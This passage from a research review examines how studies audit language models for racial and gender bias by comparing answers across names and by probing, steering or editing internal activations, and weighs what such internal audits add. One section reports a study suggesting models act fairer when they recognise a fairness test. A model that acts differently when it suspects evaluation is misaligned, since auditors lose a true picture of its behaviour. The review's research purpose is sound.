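Both groups now have the same average, (4.5, 2.5), so their average margins no longer differ. But the model now rejects application 2 under the White name, although it approved the application under both names before the edit. The edit subtracts the average effect of a name, so it can create a discordant pair when the name's effect on a particular application differs from that average.

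### Smaller gaps and their price

Karvonen and Marks found that the remaining gaps in interview rates in the four open-weight models they edited were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, including under the top-10% instruction and with General Motors in place of Meta. These gaps do not measure how many individual decisions still depend on the name.

The edit also worked for a cue other than names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference. A college also signals prestige and region, but Karvonen and Marks regard this result as their best evidence that the models had inferred race. It is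 good evidence that names and colleges affect the decision partly through something they have in common, which could be race, although social class might also contribute to both effects.

The table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and the interview rates are for prompts with company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
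|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of the changes in interview rates, cannot fully explain the increase for Gemma 3 12B. Even if the model had racial and gender gaps of 12 points each (the largest average gap in the study), the most favoured group, Black women, would have been about 12 points above the overall interview rate. Treating everyone as favourably as them would therefore have raised that rate by about 12 points. It rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general. For Mistral, the gap closed while the overall interview rate fell by 7 points, which candidates may not consider an improvement.

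Karvonen and Marks report no edits along random or unrelated directions. This matters little to an employer who only wants smaller gaps, but a test of where the gaps came from needs that comparison, which Elazar and colleagues considered essential. Random directions would probably have had little effect, since the edit changes only two directions per layer out of thousands. When Belrose and colleagues erased a small random subspace at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its predictions hardly got worse, while erasing part-of-speech information more than doubled its prediction error. A more demanding control would be to edit along a direction for a confound, such as the difference between rare and common White names. If that edit also closed the gap, the original one might have worked because it removed information about how rare a name is.

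### Why one edit transferred and the other did not

The two studies differ in too many ways to say for certain why their results differed. The clearest contrast is where they intervened. Nguyen and Tan changed one token at one layer, so information about the name could still reach later layers through other tokens. Their comparison suggests that this happened, since the gap in admissions remained even when they replaced the entire activation. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which leaves far fewer ways for that information to affect the decision.

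The directions also come from different kinds of data. Distributed alignment search adjusts hundreds of dimensions until they reproduce decisions under one prompt format, so it can easily fit patterns specific to that format. An average difference over 116 scenarios has one dimension, and the effects specific to a single scenario mostly cancel. However, a learned subspace depends on what changes the decision, while an average difference includes every difference between the groups, even those the model does not use.

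Model size may also matter. Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion parameters, while Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion. Larger models might represent race more consistently across prompts, and the smallest of their four models did have the largest drop in MMLU score. But it was also a Gemma 3 model, a family unusually sensitive to such edits.

The measures may explain part of the contrast. The bias score rises whenever a name changes a decision, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a difference between rates. Nguyen and Tan also had to equalise four groups instead of two. The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to apply the average-difference edit to Gemma 2B, first at one layer and then at all of them, and score both versions with both measures.

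### Removing only what looks like race

Sparse autoencoders could be more precise than an average difference, because they let a researcher remove only the features that clearly concern race. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) tried this with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, using prompts that stated the patient's race instead of suggesting it with a name.

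They first looked for features that predicted a patient's race from hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to words like "African American". In the smaller model, this feature also responded to mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Strengthening the feature made both models much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, and the models' explanations never mentioned race.

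Removing the representation helped in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace prompted the smaller model to invent patients who abused cocaine, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%. The pattern was the same for gestational hypertension and uterine fibroids.

The approach largely failed on more realistic tasks, in which the models read a patient's notes and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition, or read a case and decided whether to give pain medication. When Ahsan and Wallace changed only the stated race, the margin between yes and no shifted significantly in all five combinations of task and model. They then set every feature they could identify as racial to zero, seven in one model and nine in the other. The racial gap did not change in three combinations. In the other two, it shrank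 by 0.05 (from 0.51) and by 0.03 (from 0.18). Removing the features at five layers instead of one did no better. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five combinations, although it overcorrected in the cocaine task.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, the representation of race is spread more widely and mixed with clinical concepts. That would fit Tripathy and Buckmann's failure to find recognisable racial features in Gemma 3. It would also help explain why the average-difference edit, which doesn't require anyone to recognise a feature as racial, did better in hiring. But that edit may also remove information unrelated to race. This could be dangerous in medicine, because some differences between groups of patients are relevant to their treatment.

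In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu, Li and Gao found a similar limit when they suppressed race-related units. They gave three models sentences from clinical notes that hinted at a patient's race only by mentioning a language or a country, and asked the models to name the race. The bias consisted of systematic mistakes in these answers. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

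Hu and colleagues distinguished units associated with explicit racial terms, such as "Asian", from units associated with places and languages, such as "Vietnam". They reversed the activity of one kind or the other, amplified it fivefold, and reran the models on the patients they had misclassified. Reversing the explicit units eliminated each model's most common mistake. Qwen then gave the correct answer every time, and the other two did so in roughly three quarters to four fifths of cases. Reversing the units for places and languages removed only part of the bias, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same indirect information. In Llama, the place-and-language units had been more active than the explicit ones for Asian patients, so a unit's activity was a poor predictor of its influence.

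The success with explicit units is limited evidence that the method works. Suppressing units for the word "Asian" should make a model less likely to answer "Asian" about anybody, and a test on White patients whom the model had called Asian cannot show whether it still recognises Asian patients. The tests also covered only 27 patients for Qwen and 16 for Mistral. Stronger suppression did harm, and at a factor of 20 Qwen answered "unknown" 63% of the time. The partial failure is more relevant to a name audit, because a name is also an indirect cue. If a model can infer race in several ways, suppressing the units that most obviously represent race may not stop it from using the others.

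## What do internal audits find that audits of answers miss?

An internal audit might detect a bias that the auditor's prompts did not trigger, locate the cause of a gap between groups, or warn of gaps in settings that nobody has tested yet. However, it takes more work than comparing answers, and the auditor needs access to the model's internals. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, make the most direct case for detecting hidden bias. They report that models represent some groups as more competent than others, even when their answers treat the groups alike.

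### A score for expertise

The demographic directions in earlier sections represent a person's group. Fuentes and Mueller built a direction for competence instead. They wrote some sentences in which a user sounds like an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and others in which the user sounds like a beginner. Subtracting the beginners' average activation from the experts' gave them an expertise direction $e$. The expertise score is the projection onto $e$ of the activation $h$ at the last token of a prompt:

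$$E = \frac{h\cdot e}{\|e\|}.$$

If two prompts differ only in the person's race or gender, the score should be the same for both, so a difference may be a sign of hidden bias.

They first applied the score to questions about work. GPT-5 wrote 100 questions for each of 20 occupations, and Fuentes and Mueller added a line about the user, for example that she is a woman. They tested three small open-weight models: Gemma 2 with 2 and with 9 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. To look for bias in the answers, they measured reading level, on the theory that a model writes more complex text for a user it represents as an expert. For an answer with $w$ words, $s$ sentences, $y$ syllables and $a$ words that fourth-graders are unlikely to know, the reading level is the average of two standard formulas:

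$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(0.39\,\frac{w}{s} + 11.8\,\frac{y}{w} - 15.59\right) + \left(15.79\,\frac{a}{w} + 0.0496\,\frac{w}{s}\right)\right].$$

An answer of 100 words in five sentences, with 150 syllables and 20 unfamiliar words, scores about 7.0. The measure tracks difficulty. On 64 texts, each with three versions for learners of English, it averaged 8.8 for the elementary versions, 10.0 for the intermediate and 10.7 for the advanced.

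The direction also seems to be related to expertise. Scores were higher when users named an occupation relevant to their question than when they named an unrelated one. Steering towards the direction raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away from it lowered it. As in the mortgage experiment, though, the steering was much larger than the natural difference. In this case it was at least five times the average gap between the expert and beginner sentences.

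### Do race and gender change the score?

Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of answers underestimate the associations inside the models they studied. According to the main text of their paper, the smaller Gemma model gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. The larger one gave Black and Hispanic women relatively high scores and White men considerably lower ones, the reverse of the usual stereotype. Reading level hardly varied with race or gender.

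But the caption of the figure that shows these results reports no significant differences between the gender and race groups. The figure plots both expertise scores and reading levels, and it is unclear whether the caption refers to both or only to reading levels. If it refers only to reading levels, there is no contradiction. An appendix reports significant differences in expertise scores for particular occupations, but with 20 occupations, several groups and three models, some comparisons would reach significance by chance.

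Each group's score is based on the same 2,000 questions, so a paired analysis could find a statistically significant difference that is far too small to affect an answer. It would be more useful than a significance test to report the difference between two racial groups as a share of the difference between adults and children, which the models represented clearly.

The answers also showed bias. The models tended to write more complex text for users who said they had a high income, and slightly more complex text for Asian users. In the larger Gemma model, low-income users had high expertise scores, so they should have received more complex answers if the score determined reading level. The expertise score is therefore not just a more sensitive measure of reading level, and a group difference in one does not necessarily predict a difference in the other.

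All these results come from explicit labels such as "Black" or "woman". As Weeber and colleagues suggested, a model may treat such a label as a request to take the attribute into account. Only the second experiment used names.

For that experiment, Fuentes and Mueller took the 111 information technology résumés from Karvonen and Marks's audit and made versions of each with names suggesting a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. They then asked the models whether to hire the candidate. Steering with the expertise direction changed the decisions. The smaller Gemma model hired 50% of candidates without steering, 75% when steered towards expertise and 25% when steered away from it.

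They also built a second direction specifically for hiring by comparing prompts in which the résumé suited the job with prompts in which it did not. They chose the layer and token where adding this direction most increased the model's preference for "Yes" on 20 of the test prompts, so it is unsurprising that steering with it affects the model's hiring decisions.

The paper is inconsistent about names as well. The main text says that the internal signals differ between demographic groups in the hiring task, while an appendix reports no significant differences in either score. The larger Gemma model shows what is at stake:

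| Name suggests | Hired | Expertise score | Hiring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 78.4% | 67.16 | 15.98 |
| Black man | 78.4% | 67.01 | 15.96 |
| White woman | 76.6% | 67.22 | 15.39 |
| White man | 80.2% | 67.28 | 15.49 |

The hiring score is about 0.5 higher for Black names than for White ones, by far the largest racial difference in the three models. Yet the model hired exactly 174 of 222 candidates in each racial group. The score difference could reflect a hidden preference for Black candidates that doesn't affect the model's decisions, or it could be noise, since the paper gives no intervals for the scores. Each résumé appears under all four names, so a paired comparison could show whether the difference is reliable. Steering by 0.5, the size of the difference, could then show whether a shift that large changes hiring decisions.

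The evidence that the answers contain no gap is also weak. The intervals treat the four groups as separate samples and extend about nine percentage points either way for the smaller Gemma model. Llama hired 95% of candidates, which left little room for names to make a difference. Fuentes and Mueller compared a continuous internal score with a yes-or-no decision, and the margin between "Yes" and "No" might have revealed effects too small to change the decision. The experiment shows that a representation of competence can affect hiring, but not that names change this representation or that a careful audit of answers would have missed the change.

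### Broader tests of answers

An internal audit adds something only if it finds bias that a better behavioural audit would not. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, show how much a change of test can reveal. When questions on a standard benchmark lacked the information needed to answer them, GPT-4 correctly declined to pick a person 98% of the time. So Bai and colleagues adapted the psychological test that had inspired the work on word embeddings. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels next to each word.

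The bias score is the share of one group's words that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. It is about 0 for random answers and 1 for perfectly stereotyped ones. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, the answers were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

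Bai and colleagues then asked for decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend the higher-status job for the candidate with a White name. The bias was smaller when they asked about one person at a time, as most name audits do. A one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, and the score predicted decisions better than an embedding-based measure did.

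The comparison that favored testing answers over looking inside the model was lopsided. GPT-4's activations were not available, so Bai and colleagues used embeddings from two other OpenAI models instead. The decision task also closely mirrored the association test, as they acknowledge. They put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4 may partly have been keeping its decision consistent with the list it had just written.

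Other researchers have found the same contrast between direct and indirect questions. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked directly but tended to pair negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* applies the test to medicine and reports an average score of 0.38. The average was highest for race, at 0.61.

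In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave models 100 everyday dilemmas and either stated a person's race and gender or, to make the cue harder to spot, had the model work them out from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, knowing the person's identity turned decisions against that person 4.4 percentage points more often, but in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The shift remained when they counted only correctly solved puzzles.

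Shafiei and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a model's fairness depends on whether it recognises a fairness test. However, men and White people also lost favour, so much of the shift does not reflect a gap between groups. Solving a puzzle may also change how a model approaches a dilemma. A puzzle about irrelevant traits, such as eye colour, would help separate this effect from the effect of hiding the label.

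These tests weaken the claim that only an internal audit can find hidden bias. If a simple yes-or-no test shows no gap, an auditor can add details about the employer (as Karvonen and Marks did), force a choice between candidates, or use an indirect cue. None of these methods requires access to the model's internals.

### Finding the cause of a gap

Tests of answers are worse than internal audits at explaining a bias. Asking the model to explain itself may not help, since the reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's audit never mentioned race or gender. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used activations to explain why models that reject racial stereotypes when asked directly still produce them in word associations.

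Sun and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training meant to make it helpful and safe. That training reduced agreement with explicit stereotypes about Black people from 50% to 8%. But in the association task, the share of responses linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64% to 91%, where 50% would mean no bias. They suspected that the trained model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so what it had learned about avoiding racism did not apply.

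To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the association prompts and patched them into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The trained model favoured "colour" when given these activations, but "race" when given activations from racially distinctive names. In the association task itself, they then replaced the activations for the two words with activations from a phrase in which the words clearly referred to race. Biased responses fell from 97% to 71%.

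Behavioural evidence had already suggested this explanation. When Sun and colleagues replaced the two colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share of responses biased against Black people in the larger model fell to 38.5%. An auditor might have guessed the explanation from that comparison alone, and could have tested it by writing "Black people" in the prompt. The intervention adds evidence that changing how the model represents the words is enough to reduce the bias without changing the prompt. It doesn't fully explain the bias, since 71% is still far from 50%.

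Bai and colleagues got their strongest racial results with the word "black", and found less bias for African and Arab names. Their association test may therefore partly measure associations with colours. A high score is also not evidence that a model would reject Lakisha Washington's mortgage application.

Finding the cause of a gap is the best-supported reason to look inside a model that has already failed a name audit. A fix for a gap that depends on race may not work for one that comes from how rare the names are or how many tokens they contain.

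### Warnings about untested settings

A lender cannot test every prompt its staff might write, so an internal measure would be very useful if it could predict which models will discriminate in untested settings. Researchers once assumed that bias in word embeddings was predictive in roughly this way, and many worked on removing it because they expected the systems built on the embeddings to become fairer.

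Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in the systems trained on them. They measured how closely embeddings associated men and women with subjects such as careers and family, then used those embeddings to train systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to or detect hate speech. They raised and lowered the bias in the embeddings, for example by removing stereotyped sentences from the training text, and checked whether the systems' bias rose and fell with it.

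Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias measured in word embeddings with bias in the applications that used them, across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish. A few conditions produced a moderately high correlation, but most produced none or a negative one. They advised researchers to test for bias in the application itself.

Later work traced part of this failure to mismatched measurements. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words from the task tests to measure bias in the embeddings. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal measure correlated strongly with task bias when computed on the task's own data but had no correlation when computed on other data. Matching the measurement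 to the task helps, but an auditor can't do this when the goal is to warn of bias in tasks they have not yet seen.

Language models differ a good deal from these older systems, and the newer evidence is mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) finds that biases from a model's initial training can carry over to the tasks people later give it in prompts. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews some studies that found weak or negligible links between internal and task bias, and others that found stronger links, mostly in tasks such as summarising text.

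The closest test for names is *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, the study that placed 470 first names along a gender direction and found that their positions matched real-world statistics. The researchers built the direction in four open-weight models from pairs such as "she" and "he", without using names. A name's position, or gender score, became more feminine when the context mentioned a mostly female occupation, such as nurse, and more masculine when it mentioned a mostly male one. The shift was largest for names used by both sexes.

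The researchers then asked the models to identify people's occupations from short biographies. They used 270 biographies for each of 28 occupations and put all 470 names into each one, which gave more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Llama 3.1 8B recognised dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's names. For every occupation, the researchers calculated two numbers:

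- The behavioural coefficient is the correlation between the real share of women with a name and how often the model identified the occupation correctly under that name.
- The internal coefficient is the rank correlation between the name's gender score inside the model and the probability the model gave to the correct occupation.

Across the 28 occupations, the two coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral 7B. The internal coefficient was therefore informative about which occupations had a bias, but an auditor relying on it would have missed biases for nurses and journalists and suspected biases for physicians and accountants that did not appear in the predictions. The researchers conclude that detecting bias reliably from these representations remains difficult.

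Even the correlation of 0.76 overstates how useful the score would be as a warning. The internal coefficient includes the probability that the model gives to the correct occupation, so an auditor has to run the task before calculating it. She could then compare that probability directly with the share of women who have each name, without using the activations. An advance warning would have to come from activations recorded before the model processes the biographies. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks tried to predict gaps under realistic prompts from features active under simple ones, but found only a lead for further research.

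### Is it wrong to know what a name suggests?

A critic could object that an internal representation of race is not discrimination. A person can know that Lakisha is usually a Black woman's name without treating anyone unfairly, and a model can likewise represent that fact. Models need this knowledge to translate novels and answer questions about naming customs. They also need it to recognise stereotypes, which is why Bai and colleagues do not want a model with no associations.

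*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* offers good evidence for the objection. Eight models had to divide 100 points of probability among levels of social status for a person with a given surname. The models gave more high-status points to surnames associated with the Chilean elite than to common surnames, and the difference ranged from 6 points in GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 in Gemini 3.6 Flash. Rare surnames without elite associations, included as a control, did not produce the same effect.

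The models then scored matched applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Despite Gemini's strong association, its average scores for elite and common surnames differed by 0.01 points. Five of the eight models scored the two kinds of surname within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other. Across all eight, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but eight models are too few to estimate the correlation well.

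This study compared two kinds of answers without examining activations, and it concerned class in Chile rather than race in the United States. But it shows that a model can readily identify what a name suggests without using that information when there is better evidence about the applicant. A probe that identifies race with 98% accuracy shows no more than the model's ability to identify what a name suggests.

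The objection has less force against other internal measures. If an expertise score fell when a résumé carried a woman's name, the model would be representing the same qualifications as less impressive, which has no obvious legitimate use. Fuentes and Mueller therefore chose a better measure than a race probe, though their results for names are inconclusive. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, making the model represent race more strongly reduced its bias, so an auditor who scored models by the strength of their racial representations would have ranked the less biased version as worse.

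### Who can look inside?

Most outside auditors cannot run an internal audit on the leading commercial models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor only submit prompts and read outputs, from white-box access, which includes the model's weights and all its activations, with grey-box access in between. It reports that outsiders' access to internals is "currently highly limited" and that even black-box access often depends on the developer's consent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) also reports that outside researchers can mostly only query the finished system, while a company's own teams may see everything.

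In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall, Chan and their colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access. White-box access would let them search for failures with more effective attacks, interpret a model's internal workings and see how it behaves after further training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum auditors should have, on the grounds that black-box results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice and that broader access can expose trade secrets or help attackers.

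The two positions are compatible, since one is about what is sufficient and the other about what is necessary. In a name audit, the necessary part addresses whether the name changes the decision, which is what matters most to applicants. A useful compromise would be to give auditors the model's score for each possible answer, so that they could calculate the margin without seeing the weights.

A bank that builds its system on an open model such as Llama or Qwen can examine the model's internal representations, and so can an auditor it hires. Developers can run internal audits on their own closed models, although the public then has to trust their reports. Results from open models are a poor substitute for auditing closed models directly, because results differ even among small open models. Gemma and Llama responded differently to steering in both the mortgage experiment and the hiring task.

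Tripathy and Buckmann object that current audit requirements cover only outputs and miss what their steering revealed. For example, New York City's rules for automated hiring tools, which the city began to enforce in 2023, required an independent auditor to compare the rates at which a tool selected people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Those rates come from whole groups of applicants with different qualifications, so comparing them is not a name audit, and it does not use the model's activations.

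It makes sense for a rule to start with outcomes because applicants experience the decision, disparate impact law concerns results, and anyone can understand a selection rate. A rule that penalised internal signals would need a threshold, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure those signals, let alone what level is too high. A more reasonable rule could require a company to investigate the cause when an audit of answers finds a gap, and let the company decide whether to examine the model's internal representations.

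### Combining the two audits

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on both results. In the table below, an internal effect must meet two conditions. First, a change about as large as the natural difference between names, such as swapping in the activations that another name produces, must alter the decision or the margin. Second, the same change between two names of the same race must not. A successful probe does not meet this standard. Neither does steering at many times the natural difference, so the mortgage experiment does not qualify.

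Failing to find an internal effect is weaker evidence than finding one, because the auditor may have changed the wrong layer or used too small a test. A low probe score is also weak evidence. In an example from Hai and Li, the AUC falls to 0.55 on a hundred sentences, few of which mention the attribute.

| | Internal effect shown | No internal effect shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap in answers** | The name changes decisions on these prompts, and at least part of the effect passes through the activations that the auditor changed. Controls for rarity, token length and class are still necessary before she attributes it to race. She can then test whether removing the representation closes the gap. | The name changes decisions on these prompts, and the company has to deal with that whatever the cause. The effect takes a route that the auditor did not test, or her internal test was too weak to detect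 it. |
| **No gap in answers** | The model carries an effect of the name that another part of the model offsets, that is too small to change decisions, or that cancels out across applicants. The auditor should count discordant pairs and try other prompts, especially with borderline applicants. She cannot yet say that the model discriminates. | Any average gap on these prompts is probably smaller than the audit could detect. The auditor should report how large a gap she can rule out. She cannot say that the model does not represent race, or that it would be fair with other prompts or other cues. |
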